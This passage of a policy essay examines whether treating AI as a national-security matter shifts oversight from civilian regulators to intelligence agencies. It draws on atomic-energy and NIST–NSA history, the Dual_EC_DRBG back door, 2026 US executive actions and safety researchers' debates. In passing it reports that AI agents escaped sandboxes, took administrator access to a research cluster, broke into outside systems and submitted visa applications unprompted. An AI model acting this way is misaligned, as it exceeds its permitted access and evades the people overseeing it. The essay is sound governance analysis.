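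The final Act also preserved secrecy. A section headed "dissemination of information" in McMahon's first bill became "control of information", and it restricted nearly all knowledge about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power. The restriction applied as soon as anyone produced such knowledge, even if they did not work for the government. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty, compared with ten years in prison under the May–Johnson bill. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored McMahon's bill in the House, had argued that America's lead in weapons could only be temporary, while open research could keep the country ahead in science.

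This secrecy limited what civilian control could achieve. In late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners also opposed it. Because the debate was secret, they could not take their case to the public, and in January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead. In 1954 the civilian commission itself revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

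The case is an imperfect guide to AI because the commission was not a safety regulator in the usual sense. It built the bombs, and in 1946 there was no private atomic industry for it to regulate. The case shows who won control of a government monopoly, whereas the question for AI is who would supervise private companies that know more than the government does.

### The NSA and the civilian standards agency

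Computer security is a closer match, because an intelligence agency and a civilian standards body both claimed responsibility for it and private companies made most of the products. The standards body was NIST, which now houses CAISI.

In September 1984 President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-145, to protect government computers and communications. In *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, Socolar (1987) told Congress, on behalf of its audit office, that the motive was officials' fear that foreign intelligence services could combine individually harmless pieces of unclassified data into something damaging. The directive let the director of the NSA, as "national manager", review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipment for this protection. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), defence and intelligence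 agencies held 12 of the 22 votes on the committee that set detailed policy. Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence, chaired it.

*Computer Security Act of 1987*, an archive page from the privacy group EPIC, quotes a memo in which an NSA official said the agency had "engineered" the directive and so removed the National Bureau of Standards from the role. This closely fits the argument's conclusion, but the NSA needed only the president's approval and did not have to persuade the public that the nation's survival was at stake. Dan Glickman, who chaired a House subcommittee on the subject, observed that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive. However, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology noted that the review had taken nearly a year, and a former Treasury official testified that all government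 agencies had been invited to the meetings.

The NSA's supporters had a good case on the facts. Congress's auditors had surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all 25 vulnerable. Only five had at least one physical, one technical and one administrative safeguard. Latham and his colleagues told Congress that the NSA had the experience to fix this. Latham also pointed out that a steering group of civilian cabinet members sat above his committee, but few cabinet members could have second-guessed the NSA on encryption.

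The NSA and its allies then overreached. In October 1986 the national security adviser issued a policy extending protection to a wide range of "sensitive but unclassified" information, including economic, agricultural and industrial data. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, said it covered all data anyone would spend money on. Database companies, civil libertarians and engineers objected, and the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

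Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave the Bureau final authority over security standards for sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers and made the NSA's guidelines advisory. The CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* shows that the NSA had opposed an earlier version of the bill in 1986. The Bureau, a civilian body, therefore gained from the same concern about computer security that had first strengthened the NSA. But Socolar had warned that the Bureau would need much greater capability to do the job, and Kostyuk and Landau report that NIST's computer security division was short of money for decades.

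In March 1989 the heads of the two agencies signed a memorandum on how to carry out the Act. Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed for NIST. He said the agreement provided a structure for discussing conflicts between national security and civilian data issues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The memorandum set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could then go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved. The Military Liaison Committee had a similar route to the president in 1946.

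Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told Congress that this appeared to give the NSA more than the consultative role set out in the Act. NIST replied that the review covered only proposed research, not finished standards. Socolar thought the NSA could still seriously delay work that NIST considered worthwhile, though he allowed that strong leadership at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, might prevent this.

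In Kostyuk and Landau's account, NSA representatives repeatedly overrode NIST's, including on the Clipper encryption chip and on a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST's staff had wanted a signature method that industry already used. Few people outside the agencies knew about these disputes, so cryptographers thought NIST was simply ignoring them. Even the division of labour between the two agencies was partly secret, because it rested on a classified presidential directive as well as the Computer Security Act (NIST, 1991).

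### A back door in a public standard

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair shows how the NSA could still get its way after the balance of expertise had changed. Dual_EC_DRBG generates random-looking numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict these numbers can work out the keys and read the encrypted messages.

The method uses two published points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step the generator multiplies Q by a secret number, s, and outputs most of one coordinate of the result. It also multiplies P by s and uses a coordinate of that result as the next secret number.

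Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply sQ by d to get sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try the roughly 65,000 possibilities. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from P and Q alone, but whoever chose the two points could have chosen d first.

According to Kostyuk and Landau, the NSA took the method to ANSI and ISO, two standards bodies with little or no academic participation, before taking it to NIST, which had only four cryptographers. When a NIST researcher asked how the points had been chosen, the answer was that the NSA had said not to talk about it. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the method and found none, but it did not ask whether someone could have. The NSA said it needed the approval for its own devices, and in 2006 NIST recommended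 the method as one of four.

Outside researchers publicly objected to the method in 2006 and 2007, but the standards bodies did not withdraw it, according to the website Project Bullrun. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had pointed to an NSA back door. Reuters reported that the NSA had earlier paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. The NSA is responsible for protecting American communications, but it had apparently given a rival a way to read them. Bloomberg reported that in 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government altered the version in Juniper's network equipment to create their own back door.

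The evidence that the NSA knew the number d is strong but circumstantial, because nobody outside the agency has seen d. Landau served on a board that advised NIST, so she may be more sympathetic to it. But the main facts about NIST's failure come partly from its own review, and NIST had little reason to exaggerate that failure.

### Authority on paper and control in practice

NIST or its predecessor formally set the civilian standards throughout this history, but its real independence varied a great deal:

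| Period | What NIST was setting | Who had the relevant knowledge | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–77 | The first Data Encryption Standard | The NSA and a few companies such as IBM; NIST had no cryptographer | The NSA pressed for a 56-bit key instead of 64 |
| 1989–94 | Digital signatures and Clipper | The NSA, NIST staff and outside experts, but outsiders could not see the agencies' disputes | The NSA's members overrode NIST's |
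| 1997–2001 | The Advanced Encryption Standard | Universities and companies in many countries | A design by two Belgians won an open competition |
| 2004–06 | Random-number generators | Outsiders could find weaknesses, but apparently only the NSA knew how P and Q were related | NIST approved a method with a back door |
| After 2014 | New encryption standards | A larger NIST staff and outside experts, with the NSA as an adviser | NIST regained much of its reputation |

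The shorter key was much easier to break. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so eight more bits multiply the work by 256. In 1998 a $250,000 machine broke a message protected by the 56-bit standard in 56 hours. With a 64-bit key, a similar search would have taken it about 600 days.

The same 1987 Act was in force when NIST gave way over Clipper and when it later asked for designs for the Advanced Encryption Standard, so the law alone does not explain the different results. Kostyuk and Landau emphasize the spread of expertise. Few companies understood cryptography in the 1970s, but by the late 1990s NIST could invite 15 competing designs and let researchers around the world publish attacks on them.

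The NSA had also changed. In 1997 an official responsible for protecting information joined the leadership of the joint working group, where the NSA had previously placed someone from its codebreaking side. The agency also accepted looser limits on encryption exports, which gave the civilian side stronger encryption, in exchange for more money from Congress to break into foreign networks.

Cryptographers outside government also had the expertise to find the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG, and some did. But they saw the method late, and NIST did not act on their warnings. A regulator therefore needs enough expert staff to recognize when an outside objection is serious. By 2019, NIST had more than tripled the number of cryptographers it employed. It also began to require written submissions, to keep a record of who proposed each change. It still consults the NSA, as the law requires, but has promised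 to name the agency whenever it helps design a standard.

Civilian authority failed for different reasons in atomic energy and computer security. The Atomic Energy Commission had the knowledge but could not share it, whereas NIST could publish freely but often depended on the NSA to tell it what was safe. A regulator that needed the NSA to judge whether an AI model could attack a power grid would be in NIST's old position. A regulator with excellent testers whose reports were classified would be more like the commission.

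The NSA's interests might also differ from a regulator's. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that would let it manipulate another country's AI agents. A regulator would normally want the developer to fix the flaw at once.

With AI, a private developer may know more than either agency, which was hardly possible in 1946. The developer could then influence the result by choosing which agency to tell, and it might prefer one that keeps secrets to one that imposes fines. A security framing might thus strengthen the developer as much as the NSA. But it could also strengthen a regulator if legislators responded by making companies hand over their logs.

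### What would count as evidence in the case of AI

An observer should choose the tests before looking at the results, because otherwise almost any reorganization could seem to confirm the argument. These comparisons would be informative after a serious incident that officials describe as a threat to national survival:

| What to examine | Supports the argument | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
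| Reports of incidents | Developers must send full logs to an intelligence agency, while the regulator gets a summary or nothing | The regulator gets the same logs at the same time |
| Disagreements between agencies | The NSA or the Pentagon can block the regulator's decisions, especially in secret | The regulator decides after advice that it can reject |
| Publication | The regulator needs a security agency's permission to publish its findings | The regulator publishes by default and withholds only specific dangerous details |
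| Money and staff | The regulator's own budget or technical staff shrinks as work moves to a security agency | Both grow, or the regulator grows faster |
| Binding powers | Legislators move powers from the regulator to a security agency or exempt security projects from its rules | Legislators let the regulator compel tests or halt a release |

Disagreements between agencies would be the most revealing of these signs, because the cooperation between NIST and the NSA looked harmless until the two wanted different things. Budget shares can mislead. If the NSA's AI budget doubled while CAISI's grew by half, CAISI's share would fall even though it could do more than before. A staff-sharing agreement is also ambiguous, since it may help a regulator learn or leave it dependent on the other agency.

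Even if regulators clearly lost power, that would not prove that the security framing was the cause. A president who dislikes regulation might weaken CAISI to help industry, whether or not anyone calls AI a threat to survival. An intelligence agency can also take over work for ordinary technical reasons, such as when a model's main danger is its skill at hacking. The best evidence that the framing was the cause would be that officials gave national security as their reason, and that regulators kept their powers after similar incidents that officials treated as accidents. Comparisons between countries would also help, provided the regulators started with similar powers.

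Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks* reports that a new US presidential memorandum lets the director of the NSA issue emergency directives for national security systems. This increases the agency's authority, but within a field it already led.

Evidence of an intelligence agency's influence may also emerge late. The public could read the 1989 memorandum within weeks, but outsiders learned much later how the working group settled its disputes. The back door in Dual_EC_DRBG became public seven years after NIST approved the method, and only because of a leak. If an intelligence agency gained similar influence over AI testing in 2026, the public might at first see only a civilian regulator announcing its own decisions.

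## Which agencies gained authority over frontier AI

The NSA gained influence over AI testing in 2026 through a public executive order. In October, President Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Both changes look like the shift towards security agencies that the argument predicts. But neither gave an American agency the power to stop a model's release, and the executive order came before the public knew of any of the year's break-ins by AI agents.

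### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States had both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies a year earlier. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, and would not address bias or free speech. The change affected the institute's subject more than its independence, since it stayed in the science and technology department and continued to publish its findings.

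In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into CAISI. His stated reason was that national security had been an excuse for censorship and regulation, which is almost the reverse of a securitizing move. Yet he gave CAISI a narrower job that was more focused on security. It was to lead unclassified evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and to study foreign AI systems. The Pentagon and the NSA also care about these subjects, which may have made it easier to give the next such task to one of them.

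### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills less than three pages. The part on AI developers concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities, meaning roughly those that are very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA sixty days, until 1 August, to set up this arrangement:

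1. The three agencies develop a classified set of tests and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They consult other officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST.
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House adviser), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Pentagon officials.
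3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". It may also work with the government to choose those partners.

The order's thirty days end with a limited release to selected organizations, though they are often described as a period before public release. The aim is to let operators of power grids, banks and the like repair their systems before a dangerous model spreads. The public might get the model later.

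The order also says that nothing in this part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore does not empower the NSA to compel access to advanced models, and a developer that refuses the government access can still release its model.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director decides. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to where the threshold lies, but most commentators take it to include whether a particular model has crossed it. Under either reading, an intelligence official makes the final decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that this official does not come from a civilian body like NIST. NIST's director helps to shape the tests but is not among the people whom the NSA's director must consult about the determination.

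The May draft of the executive order gave no role to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, officials added the commerce secretary to the consultations in the final text and cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. In this bargaining, the security agencies lost two-thirds of their proposed testing time, which benefited the developers rather than a regulator.

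The arrangement is voluntary at some steps but not at others. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results, because the order requires the agencies to share them only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained there that the NSA makes its decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about how the NSA decides to label a model, but the agency can test an unreleased model only if somebody gives it access. In practice, then, the developer's cooperation has to come before any testing of an unreleased model, whatever the sequence on paper. After release, the NSA can use the model like any other customer.

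The order also gave duties to civilian agencies. It told the treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 2 July. CISA was to issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These duties concern defending computers and do not let a civilian agency supervise a developer.

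### Secrecy and the part left to CAISI

The order gives no reason for classifying the tests. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok gives the obvious reason that adversaries who saw the tests could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Hickok is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for democratic control of AI, and she thinks the secrecy goes much too far.

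Hickok's main complaint is that outsiders cannot check the NSA's decisions. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body. Researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Many of the security staff who protect American infrastructure will not know either. She contrasts this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish their criteria, invite comments and leave records that a court can examine.

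There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, but much less reason to withhold everything else. The NSA could announce how many models it had assessed and how many were covered, or let auditors with clearances check that it treated similar models alike, without revealing any exploits.

Hickok's comparison with drugs and vehicles is less exact, because those regulators can keep a product off the market, whereas the NSA's director can't block anything under this order. That power is why the law requires drug and vehicle regulators to follow open procedures. Coverage under the order may still help or hurt a model's developer, because the government helps choose who gets the model first. Hickok fears that the administration could use this influence to favor some companies over others, and a company that thought it had been treated unfairly would find it very hard to prove.

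As further evidence, Hickok writes that news emerged within days of the order that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model assessments. She thinks the order should have built on CAISI's existing tests with a public standard.

This request is the closest match to the argument's prediction, since loss of the freedom to publish was one of the predicted signs. It would leave CAISI somewhat like the Atomic Energy Commission, with knowledge it could not share. But Hickok's June polemic relied on news reports, and she attributes the request to the administration, not to the NSA. The request would support the argument only if the White House wanted secrecy, and it might instead have wanted to spare American companies bad publicity.

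### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon's influence comes mostly from being a customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The fact sheet accompanied a national security memorandum, signed by Trump in June, on AI in what the White House calls the national security enterprise. The agreements and the memorandum make defence and intelligence agencies heavier users of frontier models without making them supervisors of the companies. The agencies can still ask a lot of the companies because they are large customers.

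Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in a post quoted by Hickok that his department "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever".

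Here the Pentagon used a security power against a developer that wanted to limit what its models did. This is serious evidence for the worry about security agencies, because the label can deter other customers and the Pentagon did not have to prove that any model was unsafe. However, the dispute was about who sets the terms of use, not about rogue agents, and it began months before the July attack. It also did not shut Anthropic out of government altogether, since the company was negotiating safety controls with the White House in the autumn.

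### The White House Accord

Those controls come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed with Trump on 29 September. The companies pledged outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do, according to *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

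The odd name comes from a second executive order, signed by Trump the same day, which directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In most debates about AI risk, superintelligence is the thing to fear, but the order uses the word as praise, so counting alarming words in official documents would be misleading here. The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, refers to "limitless opportunities" and American leadership. According to the newspaper, Trump hoped to improve public opinion of the technology, after a Quinnipiac University poll had found 71 per cent of respondents in favour of stricter guardrails.

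By December the Accord had some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports on a 3 December meeting between the signatories and the administration. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The monitoring is partly meant to ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is broadly what went wrong in July.

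These are risk management tools, much more like bank regulations than a military response. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest sellers of cloud computing, are not among the six signatories. This would matter in an outbreak because rogue agents would quite possibly be running on servers like theirs.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, in a post on his own social network. Despite the name it is a committee. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that it followed his meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies the week before. Four officials lead it:

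- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is a vice chair.
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, is a vice chair.
- Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, is the third vice chair.

Vance and Hegseth are members too, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and the outside participants include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump did not say in his announcement what authority the Force would have.

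The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this gave the Force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a separate report on cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability", which is the subject closest to rogue agents.

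Having an intelligence chief in the chair supports the argument less strongly than it seems to, because Trump may have chosen Clayton for his experience as a regulator instead of for his present office. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and he has cited its work and that of the Federal Reserve as examples of regulators developing risk models together with an industry. The office itself would have gained authority if his successor as Director of National Intelligence inherited the chair, but if Clayton kept the chair after leaving the intelligence post, the choice would look like one about him personally.

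The division of work within the Force is more informative than its leadership. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build the system through which AI laboratories warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the Accord. A Pentagon official is therefore designing the channel for the most important information, while CAISI, which tests the models, has no published role in running it. Whether CAISI gets the same reports as the Pentagon, and as quickly, will be a good test of the argument.

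Unlike the June order, the Force has dealt with rogue behaviour from the start. Its first case was a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification, weak corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. The Force itself has no evident power to punish anyone, but the agencies its leaders run have ample power to do so.

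CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that at a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. That fear was reasonable, because the 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire in December. CNA adds that the developers had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

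### Reliance on existing law

The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its October meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. In *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Gold (2026) likewise describes the Force as focused on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This is a hard case for securitization theory because an intelligence chief leads the response to AI, as might happen with a securitized issue, but nobody has asked an audience to accept that the usual rules should be set aside.

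The Force could still prove less restrained than this suggests. Current law includes the Defense Production Act and the president's economic emergency powers as well as consumer protection, so a government could impose extraordinary measures on AI companies without passing a new statute. Much depends on which statutes the Force uses. The charter reportedly also proposes to examine whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report breaches.

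So far the response looks like ordinary law enforcement. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a separate task force at the Justice Department. A memorandum of 13 October created it, and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, coordinates criminal and civil cases across the department, sets priorities for them and acts as the main contact with Clayton's group. The memorandum mainly covers misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudulent people or companies. It would be hard to apply to an agent that nobody directed, because prosecutors need a defendant.

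The June order has the same limitation. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. To bring a case over the July attack, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had the state of mind the crime requires.

Officials have also passed up at least one chance to raise public alarm. On 3 December, after AI companies made discoveries that bear on cryptography, the methods that keep data secret, members of the Force and the companies repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Whether or not that assessment is right, a government looking for a reason to invoke national survival would have been unlikely to volunteer it.

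Some legislators think the response is too weak. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing. They wanted agencies to test more rigorously for models that evade their sandbox, the isolated environment where developers run them. Congress could strengthen a civilian body while describing the problem as one of security, as it did for the National Bureau of Standards in 1987, but it had not done so by early December.

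### What civilian bodies gained

The European Commission gained the largest new powers in 2026. Since August, its AI Office has been able to use its powers over developers under the AI Act. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the office. No American agency, civilian or military, gained comparable powers. The European Union had adopted the law in 2024 as product regulation with added provisions on large-scale risks, and intelligence agencies have no formal role in enforcing it.

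The American states of California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier models. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and gives developers 72 hours. These duties are legally binding, unlike anything the Force has arranged, but they are fairly modest, since none of these states has a laboratory that could test a model independently.

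The states could lose some of this authority. In June the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a national framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. If Washington replaces the states' powers with only a voluntary accord, civilian oversight will shrink because of a dislike of regulation, whether or not the intelligence agencies gain authority.

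An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC has an inquiry into the AI industry, according to the Reuters report *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC may obtain message logs through the inquiry that the NSA would have to request. Ferguson's seat among the Force's leaders could help the inquiry by giving the FTC early news of incidents, but it could equally discourage him from suing companies whose cooperation the White House wants.

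### What the dates allow

The rogue agent incidents cannot have caused Executive Order 14409, because they became known only after Trump signed it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, six weeks after the signing. Agents had entered outside systems as early as April, but Anthropic did not discover this until July. Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that the order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico had already published on 22 May.

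| Change | When officials decided on it | Who gained | Could the 2026 break-ins have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names for the British and US institutes | February and June 2025 | Nobody gained binding powers | No |
| Enforcement of the EU's rules on general-purpose models | 2024, to begin in August 2026 | The European Commission | No |
| California's law on frontier models | September 2025 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
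| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Early 2026 | The Pentagon, as a customer | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Mainly the NSA | No |
| FTC inquiry | Before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, according to Axios | The FTC, within its existing powers | Not the July attack |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Outside auditors, but no agency | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | The Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon and the FTC | Yes |
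| Justice Department task force | 13 October 2026 | The Justice Department, within its existing powers | Yes, though the memorandum stresses human misuse |

The more likely trigger for the June order was Claude Mythos. Anthropic had announced a preview of this model in April but released it only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order closely fits this concern about hacking. It requires tests of hacking ability, lets trusted partners start fixing flaws before others, and gives the Treasury a role alongside the NSA, presumably because banks are an obvious target. It refers to adversaries, criminals and external threats but never mentions a model that acts without instructions.

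The order is therefore some evidence of what happens when officials see an AI model as a national security matter for reasons other than rogue agents, though not of how the government responds to rogue agents themselves. Officials gave the central decision to an intelligence agency, the NSA, when CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, was already testing models. The security framing is not the only explanation, because the NSA knows more about breaking into computers than CAISI does, and a government that cared only about technical skill might have made the same choice. No one had to claim that the nation's survival was at stake, either. The order refers only to "new national security considerations", a mild phrase that could apply to many routine government actions.

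The break-ins are more likely to have influenced what happened in the autumn. Officials acted after the disclosures, the Accord's monitoring targets models that enter systems unexpectedly, and the Force began with such a case. But by then Trump had other reasons to act, including Amodei's essay and the industry's own requests for rules. In his announcement, Trump presented the Force as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI as well as to protect Americans.

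Michael's reporting system is the most plausible case of a security agency gaining new authority because of rogue agents. The summer's late disclosures created the need for it, and it would give the Pentagon early warnings that no agency received before. An intelligence or defence agency that gets these warnings first can also decide what everyone else is told. The Force has not yet announced who will receive the reports or whether companies may decline to send them.

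## How safety researchers have argued over bringing in national security agencies

Some AI safety researchers have long wanted defence and intelligence agencies to take a leading role, because they doubt that companies or civilian regulators could handle a very dangerous system. Others fear that these agencies would turn the problem into a contest with China and push aside the people who study the danger. The argument predates the break-ins of 2026 and became prominent in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*.

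### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and by then he ran an investment firm focused on advanced AI. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Axios called his 165-page essay useful but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation.

Aschenbrenner begins his case with the risk of theft. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that American AI companies protect their weights little better than an ordinary start-up protects its software, and that they are even more careless with their algorithmic secrets, the techniques for building the next model. He worries most that China will steal a model that can do AI research by itself, just before such models begin to improve one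 another quickly. China could then catch up at once, and both countries would race ahead without stopping to make the systems safe.

He therefore also sees a national lead as a safety measure. With a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, the United States could spend six months on safety at the critical moment without falling behind.

Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can protect such a lead alone. He cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights even after a company's crash effort to secure them, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers with security clearances working in secure rooms, and regular test attacks by the NSA. He admits that this would slow research but would rather work at 90 per cent of the speed and keep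 the lead than lose all of it to spies.

Some of these measures would also make an outbreak less likely, since a barrier that stops a spy from taking the weights may also stop rogue agents from copying them. Aschenbrenner similarly says that an isolated data centre is the obvious place to test a system that might escape. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around their isolation and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, so his complaint about weak internal controls was fair.

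Another chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture with the AI and cloud companies, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than outright nationalization. Congress would fund it, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competing companies would be tempted to neglect safety. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a period when the situation might change every week, which he says would be "more like fighting a war".

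Aschenbrenner discusses rogue AI in the chapter, writing that the project would have to keep its own systems from seizing control and shut down any that escaped from other countries' careless projects. But he gives much more attention to the Chinese government and its spies.

He says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation, but he is clearly recommending the project too, since he calls it the only sane option and says an earlier start would be better. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system hacking critical systems by itself, to change minds in Washington. The July attack was fairly close to that, and the government responded with a voluntary accord and a committee. His deadline has not passed, but so far officials have reacted much less dramatically than he expected.

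*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the argument about espionage even more strongly, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. It also notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI that matches human abilities.

A government project might not be able to keep the lead it was meant to protect. Aschenbrenner thinks only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough, so guards and vetting could contain it. RAND, an American research organization, considers such insights much harder to contain than model weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. If RAND is right, a secret project might keep its weights safe and still lose much of its lead.

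### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also want governments to treat superintelligence as a national security matter, but they think a Manhattan Project to build it would be a disaster. Hendrycks is a prominent AI safety advocate, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had recently won a major defence contract. They argue that China would see the project's compound by satellite and would not wait for the United States to win.

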